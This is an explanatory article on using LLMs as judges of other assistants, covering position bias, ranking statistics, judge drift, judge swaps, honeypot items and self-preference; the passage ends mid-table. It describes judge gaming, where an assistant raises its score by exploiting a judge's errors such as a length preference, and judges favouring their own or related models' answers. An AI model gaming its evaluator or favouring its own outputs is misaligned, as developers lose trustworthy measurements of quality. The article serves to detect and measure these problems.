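# Judge gaming and judge drift in LLM-based evaluation of assistants, and how judge swaps and honeypot items detect them

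## How an LLM judge produces scores and rankings

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the answers of other language models. A developer might use one to compare two versions of a chat assistant on open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing a travel post or explaining inflation to a child. Human comparison is slow and expensive, so the developer gives the answers to the judge with grading instructions and uses its verdicts in place of human ones. The term "LLM judge" also covers the model's prompt, the rubric (the written criteria), and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Changing the model or any of these can change the scores.

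Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared GPT-4 with human graders on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81%.

*Judge gaming* is a rise in an assistant's score that comes from exploiting the judge's errors rather than from better answers, whether or not anyone intended it. An assistant that writes ever longer answers because its judge overrates length is gaming the judge. *Judge drift* is a change over time in how a judge scores the same answers, for example after a provider updates the model behind it. Developers can check for these problems with a *judge swap*, in which they score the same answers again with a different judge. They can also plant *honeypot items*, which have a known correct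 score that the judge should give every time. Both checks use the scores from a judging pipeline, which depend on several choices within the pipeline.

### From answer to verdict

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a typical pipeline in full. The study used 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous systems and votes for one. Each judge received the request and the two answers, labeled only Response A and Response B. The prompt instructed the judge to decide which response served the request better, allowed up to three sentences of justification, and required a verdict of A, B or tie on the last line. A small program, the parser, then read that line.

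Verdicts can go missing at this stage. In a trial run, a limit of 300 tokens (word fragments) cut off some of the judges' responses, so Han and Kim raised it to 1,024. In the final run, the parser failed on at most four responses per judge, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of its 10,000 requests. Han and Kim treated both parsing failures and refusals as missing. A loss this small hardly matters unless the refusals fall mainly on one system's answers.

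This format, with two answers side by side, is called *pairwise* judging. In *pointwise* judging, the model sees one answer and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. In either format, the prompt can include a reference solution, which helps on tasks the judge handles poorly. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

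Pointwise judging of nine systems takes nine scores per question, while comparing every pair takes 36 comparisons. But pointwise scores are coarser than their scale suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers from 0 to 100. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, mostly multiples of five, and the scale carried about as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels. When the judges gave accept-or-reject verdicts instead, answers tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts.

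Pairwise comparison can recover differences that a coarse score hides, but it may also produce winners where there is no real difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs for which the reference labels preferred one answer. When comparing those pairs directly, GPT-5 picked a side 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two OpenAI judges on 29 pairs of closely matched answers. The judges kept naming winners even though their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. Yagubyan chose the pairs to be close and had no correct verdicts to check against, so some of those winners may have been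 real. Even so, a pairwise verdict shows which answer the judge prefers but not by how much, so a long run of narrow wins can look like a large lead.

### Judging each pair in both orders

Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, and swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Newer models still do this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency rates from 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

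Asking in both orders separates the two influences. Gondara and colleagues treat each verdict *v* as a margin in favour of whatever stands in slot A, made up of a preference *q* for the candidate answer and a preference *b* for the slot. When the candidate moves from slot A to slot B, *q* changes sign and *b* does not:

$$v_{\text{forward}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{reversed}} = -q + b$$

Half the sum of the two verdicts is therefore the slot preference, *b*, and half the difference is the preference for the answer. On a scale from −2 to 2, *b* averaged −0.33 for a DeepSeek and a Qwen judge, which favoured the second slot, and +0.89 for an Nvidia Nemotron judge, which strongly favoured the first. Because the judges favour different slots, no standard correction can fit all three.

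When the judge picks different winners in the two orders, Zheng and colleagues record a tie, as do Han and Kim, and they count a win only if the same answer wins both times. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a procedure that draws the winner at random instead. Asking the judge only once, with the order chosen at random, takes less compute and evens out position bias over many pairs, but leaves it in each verdict. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which the judge answers three times, the majority wins and a three-way split is a tie. Such repetition reduces chance variation but does not address position bias unless the order also changes.

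The way ties are counted also affects the win rate. Suppose two judges compare a new assistant with an old one on the same 100 requests, and each tie counts as half a win. One judge gives the new assistant 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties, a win rate of 65%. The other gives it 30 wins, 15 losses and 55 ties, a win rate of 57.5%. Both judges prefer the new assistant two to one when they don't call a tie. For this reason, Gondara and colleagues compare win rates only when they come from the same judge, a restriction that matters for anyone running a judge swap.

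### From verdicts to a ranking

Pointwise scores usually end up as an average per system, and pairwise verdicts as a win rate. A raw win rate is misleading when systems have met different opponents, since a mediocre system can do well against weak ones. Many leaderboards therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength θ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

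Fitting means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so one system can sit at zero.

If assistant X beats assistant Y in 75 of 100 comparisons, its odds of winning are 3 to 1 and the gap between their strengths is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If Y beats a third assistant, Z, in 2 of every 3 comparisons, the odds are 2 to 1 and the gap is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Setting Z's strength to 0 gives Y a strength of 0.69 and X a strength of 1.79. X and Z have not been compared, but the model predicts odds of 6 to 1, so X should win about 86% of the time. If they had been compared and X had won only 60%, the fitted strengths would have been a compromise between the three results. No set of strengths can reproduce the preferences of a judge that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

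Han and Kim count a tie as half a win for each system. They also give each system half an imaginary win against every system it was compared with, because a system that never lost would otherwise get an infinite strength.

It helps to convert strengths back into probabilities before reading much into a ranking, because a ranking has a first and a last place even when the models are close. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) fitted strengths to human preferences over marketing ideas, and found that the top model would beat the bottom one in only about 61% of comparisons.

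### Measuring agreement with kappa and tau

To compare a judge with people, or with another judge, one can count how often their verdicts match. Raw agreement flatters everyone, because two judges who flip coins between A and B already agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two judges in Yagubyan's study agreed on 76% of questions. The agreement expected by chance was about 51%, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.51.

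*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest set of such comparisons, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, drawn from nine providers and run on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with human labels exceeded its kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation, accounts for only a small part of this gap. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.78, well above the roughly 0.48 reported for such a judge. Ties probably account for most of the rest, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while kappa includes all three verdicts. In the 2023 data of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement with humans fell from 85% to 66% once ties counted, and 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49. On RewardBench,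 whose labels contain no ties, the average gap is only about 10 points, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

Kappa concerns single verdicts. For whole rankings the usual measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If *C* pairs agree and *D* pairs are reversed,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

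Nine systems form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and each reversed pair lowers tau by 2/36, about 0.06.

| Kendall's tau, nine systems | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.89 | 34 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.00 | 18 | 18 |

Han and Kim compared judges' rankings with those of human voters, with tau values including 0.89 and 0.67. Even a seemingly high tau of 0.67 can mean that the winner fell to seventh place or that the top four came out in reverse order. Both involve six reversals, so tau does not distinguish them.

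Two versions of the measure treat tied scores differently. Gondara and colleagues give the example of three answers whose true order is a, b, c and a judge that accepts a and b and rejects c. Tau-a divides by all three pairs and gives 0.67. Tau-b adjusts for the tie and gives 0.82, although anyone who used this judge to find the best answer would pick a only half the time.

### Reliability and validity

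A judge is *reliable* if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and *valid* if the verdict is right. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty point out in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) that a model can be reliably wrong. They also warn against making a judge look reliable by fixing its random seed, since that only repeats one draw from the verdicts the model might have given.

Yagubyan measured the variation by asking each judge the same pairwise question 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 repetitions for a majority vote to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. The order of the answers varied between trials, so position may account for part of the variation. The study used only 29 questions and two older judges from one provider, so the exact figures will not carry over to other settings.

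Repeating the judgment reduces that kind of noise but not an error that the judge makes every time, as the results of Norman and colleagues show. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, and swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, its reliability was 0.979, but its kappa was 0.289, the third lowest. MiniMax M2.7 was less reliable than most judges on JudgeBench (0.878) but had the fifth-highest kappa, 0.715, so a developer who chose between these two on repeatability would pick the less accurate judge.

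A judge's validity also depends on what counts as a right verdict for the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but near the bottom at identifying correct answers on JudgeBench. None of these figures measures change over time. Norman and colleagues collected all their data within five weeks, and they acknowledge that providers sometimes alter hosted models without notice.

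### Where gaming and drift enter the score

Suppose a judge gave last year's answers, *x*, an average score J₁(*x*), and this year the judge, perhaps altered, gives the new answers, *y*, an average of J₂(*y*). The reported improvement splits into two parts:

$$J_2(y) - J_1(x) = [J_2(y) - J_1(y)] + [J_1(y) - J_1(x)]$$

The difference J₂(*y*) − J₁(*y*) measures judge drift by comparing the scores that two states of the judge give the same answers. The difference J₁(*y*) − J₁(*x*) keeps the judge the same and changes the answers. It includes any real improvement and any gaming, which cannot be separated using that judge's scores alone because both raise them. A judge swap can help separate them by rescoring the answers with a grader whose errors may be different. Honeypot items can reveal drift because the planted answers and their correct scores never change.

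Gaming does not require training. In *best-of-n* selection, a system generates n answers to a request and submits the one a judge scores highest. The judge that picks the answer is the *selector*, and the judge that gives the reported score is the *evaluator*. If one model does both jobs, it grades answers that were selected partly because of its own scoring mistakes.

"Honeypot" is a computer security term for a decoy set out to attract intruders. Most papers in this field instead call honeypot items anchor, control or gold items, and a fixed collection of them with frozen human labels is an *anchor set*. Gondara and colleagues use "anchor" differently, for a fixed answer that the judge compares with every candidate. This answer need not have a known correct score.

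## Why rankings change when the judge is swapped

When two judges score the same answers, their averages almost always differ, and their rankings often do too. The two kinds of change have different causes. Let *s* be the average score that judge *j* gives system *i*, and split it into four parts:

$$s_{ij} = q_i + c_j + d_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *q* is the quality of the system's answers, and *c* is the judge's *severity*, which moves every system's score by the same amount (a harsh judge has a negative *c*). The *judge-by-system interaction*, *d*, is the part of the judge's error that raises or lowers a particular system's score. For each judge, *d* averages zero across the systems, because any error common to all of them counts as severity. The last term, ε, is noise that would change if the judge ran again or the developer had drawn other questions.

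Severity cancels when one judge compares two systems:

$$s_{1j} - s_{2j} = (q_1 - q_2) + (d_{1j} - d_{2j}) + (\varepsilon_{1j} - \varepsilon_{2j})$$

Suppose systems X, Y and Z have qualities of 8.0, 7.5 and 7.0. Judge 1 makes no errors. Judge 2 scores 1.5 points too low but favors system Y, and Judge 3 scores 1 point too high and favors system Z.

| System | Judge 1 | Judge 2, severity only | Judge 2, with interaction | Judge 3, severity only | Judge 3, with interaction |
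|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Y | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Z | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

With severity alone, all three judges rank X first, Y second and Z third. With the interactions, each judge has a different winner.

Noise can also change the ranking. If X's lead over Y under Judge 1 has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across questions, Y comes out ahead in about 16% of evaluations with 25 questions and almost never with 400. Adding questions does not reduce Judge 2's bias toward Y.

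Differences in judge severity leave ranks unchanged only if every judge scores every system. If Judge 2 scored only X and Judge 3 scored only Z, Z would beat X by 8.0 to 6.5 even without any interaction between judge and system. A leaderboard runs this risk when it changes its judge but keeps earlier entrants' scores.

A judge's severity also matters when an evaluation has a pass mark. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, five judges rescored the same answers, and the lenient ones gave scores 6 to 18 points higher than a pool of human graders did. With a pass mark of 50, an offset of that size can turn failures into passes without changing how the systems rank.

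A judge can treat all systems alike and still rank them in the wrong order if its scale is uneven. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that treating systems alike is enough to recover the true ranking when answers have two quality levels, but not when they have three or more. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2 points. One system earns 2 on half the questions and 0 on the rest, averaging 1.0. Another earns 1 on 90% of questions and 0 on the rest, averaging 0.9. A judge that gives 1-point answers 1.5 on average, but scores the others correctly, puts the second system ahead, 1.35 to 1.0.

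Scores alone never reveal a system's true quality, *q*. If every judge overrates long answers, they will all score a verbose system too high, and their shared error will be mistaken for quality.

### A preregistered test against human votes

In pairwise judging, each verdict compares two answers under the same judge, so a judge's severity cannot change the ranking. If two judges see the same pairs and rank the systems differently, the cause is interaction or noise. Han and Kim tested how large the differences are in a preregistered study, fixing the hypotheses, sample and analysis code before they requested the verdicts.

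A common reading of earlier work such as JuStRank (Gera and colleagues, 2025) is that judges can disagree with people about many individual answers and still rank the systems much as people do. JuStRank, in Han and Kim's summary, rated 48 judge set-ups by how well their rankings matched a leaderboard based on human judgments. Han and Kim based their main hypothesis on this reading, predicting that the median kappa with the human vote would be below 0.6 and the median tau with the human ranking above 0.8.

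The 4,000 battles covered 33 pairings of nine systems, and the voter had picked a side in each battle. The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted. But the prediction of stable rankings failed, because the median tau was only 0.67, and values for individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Correct conclusions | Pairs with a conclusion, of 23 |
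|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 23 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 | 21 |

The last two columns cover the 23 pairs where human votes favoured one system by more than chance would explain. A judge's result on a pair counts as a conclusion if the win rate from its votes passes the same test. *Precision* is the share of the judge's conclusions that match the human one, and *coverage* is the share of the 23 pairs for which it has a conclusion.

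Developers without human labels often repeat an evaluation with a judge from another provider and trust what both judges find. Han and Kim tested this with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. Average precision rose from 0.80 for single judges to 0.90 for conclusions that two judges shared, but the whole gain came from checking Luna's conclusions against a second judge. Luna alone was right no more often than chance. When a second judge had to agree with it, seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right, but the other 15 of the 23 pairs no longer had a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so replication added nothing. A developer who sees two judges agree cannot tell whether the second judge filtered out errors or added nothing.

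More verdicts would not have corrected the weaker judges. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs in which one system had won at least 60% of the human vote and drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each. They checked whether a judge named the human winner in at least 95% of the samples. Haiku and Flash-Lite did so on 22 pairs with samples of 25 verdicts. Sonnet failed at every sample size on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

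Such failures suggest interaction, which Han and Kim measured directly. They compared the share of battles that each provider's systems won according to the judge with the share they won according to human voters. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
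| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own provider's systems, but Haiku marked Anthropic's down and OpenAI's Luna strongly preferred Anthropic's, so the provider's identity explains only part of the pattern. Showing that a judge favours answers because they are its own requires a controlled comparison. The preferences were large enough to move systems several places, with Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh of nine by the voters but fourth by the Opus and Sonnet judges. All five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than the voters did. If that is an error, swapping one of these judges for another would not reveal it.

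Han and Kim registered six judges but dropped an open-weight model after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, citing logistics. They also changed the majority-vote rule at that stage, which affects none of the hypotheses, and never ran one planned baseline. The votes date from 2025 and record which answer users preferred, which may not be the more correct one. That may be why the two larger Anthropic models matched the votes less well than Haiku and Flash-Lite did.

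The biggest uncertainty is why Luna did poorly. It ran with its reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning, and Han and Kim cannot say whether the model or the setting was responsible. The apparent benefit of replication depends on Luna. Haiku also ran with reasoning off and matched the voters well, so the setting doesn't make every judge perform poorly, though it may have hurt Luna.

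### How much one judge varies by itself

Some disagreement between judges is noise that would also appear if a single judge ran twice. Han and Kim ran LLM judges three times on about 500 battles. Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times on every battle, while Luna did so on 81% of them.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, studied this variation with four judges on Google's cloud platform. Each judge's reported version stayed fixed and its temperature was zero, settings that many developers expect to give identical verdicts. The judges compared stored answers from ten systems with a reference model's answers, repeating each comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests from Chatbot Arena, the chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may be too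 low because the platform could have returned some saved responses instead of running the judge again.

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but most of these changes averaged out, and the same systems made its top three and top five in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent. In more than half of the pairs of runs, the two runs put different sets of systems in the top three.

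The choice of questions added more uncertainty than the judge did. Ayyagari repeatedly redrew the questions at random from the original set and checked whether neighbours in the ranking kept their order. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were too close to separate. Removing the judge's own variation from the calculation did not change that number.

Changing the judge altered the rankings more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, the average tau between two runs of the same judge was 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the judge, while tau between two different judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.87. A length limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and some of the gap may exist because judges penalised these incomplete answers differently. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests that the limit barely affected, tau between different judges was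 0.87 to 0.96.

Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings among these systems, based mostly on how vendors position their models and on public leaderboards. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. Rerunning Gemini alone would not have revealed that the other four failed in at least one run of another judge.

### Five models that judge one another

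In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then judge all the answers, including their own. Because every model judged every answer, this design can separate severity from interaction.

| Answering model | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
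| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

The Llama judge ranks Claude first, the GPT-5.2 judge ranks itself first, and the Gemini and Claude judges both rank Gemini first. Under the Qwen judge, Gemini and Qwen tie for first place when scores are rounded to two decimals, although the other four judges all rank Qwen last.

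Zhu and colleagues estimate each judge's offset separately for each answering model, so the offsets combine severity and interaction. Their variance averages about 0.53 across the five models. Based on the scores in the table, about 0.32 of this comes from severity, which cannot change the ranking, and 0.21 from interaction, which can. A judge's severity also depends on the benchmark. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but gave scores below the panel average on MindEval, a test of mental health support.

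To counter these offsets, Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges. The first answer goes to the first judge, the second to the next, and so on around the panel, with the questions shuffled beforehand so that no judge gets all the questions of one kind. Each judge's offset is its distance from the panel's average, so the offsets add up to zero when every judge has the same number of turns. For *n* questions and *B* judge calls per question, the variance that remains, apart from differences between questions, is

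$$V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nB}, \qquad V_{\text{rotated}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nB}$$

where "random" means picking a judge at random for each answer.

With five calls per question on MT-Bench, a single judge picked a different winner than the full panel did in 51% of simulated evaluations. Random assignment did so in 33% and rotation in 20%. With 50 calls, rotation disagreed with the panel in 0.2% of simulations, while a single judge still disagreed about half the time. These simulations treat the panel's average as correct, so rotation reproduces any error that the whole panel shares.

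### Whether quality gaps explain the stable rankings

Other studies report that rankings change little when the judge is swapped. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, had GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same 1,300 samples from a benchmark of Chinese university exam questions. The judges' rankings had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.847, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of judge matters little.

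The contrast is partly due to the statistics used. Spearman's correlation and tau both compare rankings, but Spearman's is usually higher. In Han and Kim's data, the Opus and Sonnet judges each had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the human ranking and a tau of 0.67, which counted as evidence against stability. A minimum of 0.847 is better, but systems can still change places.

The systems may also have been further apart in quality. The decomposition predicts that a judge will reverse the ranking of two systems when its bias toward the worse one exceeds the quality gap, so the same judges should look reliable on widely spaced systems and unreliable on close ones. Brocai and Becker (2026), cited by Han and Kim, found that disagreement in a text-ranking task was concentrated on pairs with small quality gaps.

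Zhu and colleagues' results mostly fit the idea that judges disagree more about rankings when models score close together. On MT-Bench, the top three models are within 0.14 points of one another on average, and the judges other than Qwen disagree only about the order of those three. On MindEval, the top model leads by 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and four of the five judges produce the same ranking. Ayyagari's comparison also supports this, since the same ten systems were easier to separate on AlpacaEval, where the judges also agreed more. In *Creativity Benchmark*, the gaps are very small, with people preferring the top model to the bottom one only 61% of the time. The LLM judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with the human rankings.

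But the size of the gap between two assistants does not fully explain whether their ranking changes. Opus, Sonnet and Luna failed on 6 to 16 of Han and Kim's 23 pairs, even though the voters had clear preferences on all of them. The Qwen judge erased a 1.6-point gap between itself and Gemini. GPT-5.2 and Gemini are less than 0.1 points apart on MindEval, yet all five judges put them in the same order.

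The kind of task probably also matters. An exam answer is largely right or wrong, so a judge's preferences have less influence than they do on an open-ended request. GPT-4o's kappa with human graders on the exam questions was 0.91, far higher than any in Han and Kim's study. Many of the 17 systems in Zhang and colleagues' main results scored within a point of their neighbours on a 100-point scale, so if the samples came from similar systems, large gaps cannot be the main reason for the agreement. None of these studies varied the gaps while keeping the task and judges fixed, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes.

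### Why agreement does not certify a result

Agreement between several judges is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far judges' errors are from independent. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study used 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the majority label as correct.

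For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes say nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err together. The average was 0.391. The variance of an average of *k* equally correlated errors is (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* times that of a single error, while for independent errors it would be 1/*k*. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

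$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

However many judges with this correlation one adds, the number never passes 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison slightly favors the best single judge, because a developer needs correct labels to know which judge that is.

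Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two judges from the same family and 0.39 between two from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, so ambiguous items were not the main cause of the correlation. Kohli found an effective panel size of 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. Kohli did not test grading open-ended answers against a rubric, where errors might overlap less.

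Han and Kim found a similar pattern with Chatbot Arena votes. In battles where all three low-cost judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened 3.5% of the time. They also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges evaluated 1,460 battles. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

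These last two results are weaker evidence of shared error than they seem, because each battle has only one human vote. Suppose 75% of users would prefer one answer. Three judges that always pick the majority's choice would all disagree with the voter 25% of the time without making a mistake. If their disagreements were independent, all three would disagree with the voter only 1.6% of the time. Pooling the votes for each pair of systems removes much of this noise, and after pooling, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. Kohli's results, which use 100 labels per item, are stronger evidence that errors are correlated.

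Judges' errors on the same items can affect all systems equally and leave the ranking intact. If the errors favour some systems, they distort the ranking, and every judge that makes the same errors confirms the wrong order. Judges that score the same answers may also all rank a system too high because the questions happened to suit it, and only new questions would reveal that.

### Running and reading a judge swap

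A swap should change the judge and as little else as possible. The developer generates the answers once, stores them and gives every judge the same prompt, rubric and rule for ties. If the answers are compared in pairs, each judge sees every pair in both orders. Reasoning settings should match as closely as the providers allow, and the developer should record any difference, since a setting like Luna's can make the result impossible to interpret. The developer should also regenerate truncated answers before the judges see them.

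Every judge then scores every system on every question. If one judge refuses a question, the simplest fix is to leave that question out for all judges. Rotating judges is a cheap way to get a final score, but the developer needs the full grid of scores to find out how the judges differ. The full grid need not be expensive, since the judging in Han and Kim's study cost about $157.

Each judge should also run more than once, because a ranking change after a swap means little if rerunning the same judge changes the ranking just as much. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, with caching turned off so that the provider does not return a stored verdict.

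The most useful number to compare is the gap between two systems. Subtracting the gap under judge *k* from the gap under judge *j* removes both quality and severity:

$$(s_{1j} - s_{2j}) - (s_{1k} - s_{2k}) = (d_{1j} - d_{2j}) - (d_{1k} - d_{2k}) + \text{noise}$$

In Zhu and colleagues' table, the GPT-5.2 judge scores GPT-5.2 higher than Gemini by 0.47 points, while the Gemini judge scores it lower by 0.17. The gap changes by 0.64 points, give or take roughly 0.2, although the panel's average scores for the two models differ by only 0.03. Neither judge alone can support a claim that one model is better. A gap can also change without favouritism, because judges use different amounts of the scale. The Qwen judge's five averages span 0.15 points and the Claude judge's span 2.7, so gaps shrink under Qwen whichever systems it favours.

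A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of these gaps. The developer randomly draws questions with replacement to make a sample as large as the original, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. All the scores for a question must stay together, because the systems' scores on the same questions are correlated. Ayyagari suggests treating two neighbouring systems as tied unless their order holds in at least 97.5% of the samples.

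If swapping the judge moves all the scores by about the same amount, the judges differ in severity, and their scores should not appear side by side without an adjustment. If the order changes only among systems that the bootstrap cannot separate, those systems are tied. If a gap between systems changes by more than the noise allows, at least one judge is harsher or more lenient toward some systems than others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) similarly recommends, when replacing a judge, calibrating if only the zero point has moved and rescoring if the ranks have changed. Judges differ this much even on systems that nobody tuned to score well with them, so a changed gap alone is not evidence of judge gaming.

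Finding out which judge is right takes human labels, but not many. In Han and Kim's study, for pairs where voters preferred one system at least 60% of the time, 25 votes per pair were enough to identify the preferred system in 15 of the 23 pairs, 50 in another seven, and 100 in the last. Closer pairs need more votes. The labeled questions should be a random sample that includes some on which every judge gave the same verdict, because labeling only the disagreements would not reveal errors the judges share.

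## How judges favour their own answers, and how to measure it

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own answers, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. The simplest test is to count how often a judge picks its own answer over a competitor's, but that count also rises when the judge's answers are better. It can therefore make a strong model look biased and hide bias in a weak one.

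In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question. It saw them in random order without the models' names, scored them from 0 to 5 and ranked them. The win rates below give the share of competitors that a model's answers beat, first when the model judged them itself and then when the other seven did. The rates for the other judges are derived from the published rank figures.

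| Model | Win rate, judging itself | Win rate, other judges | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
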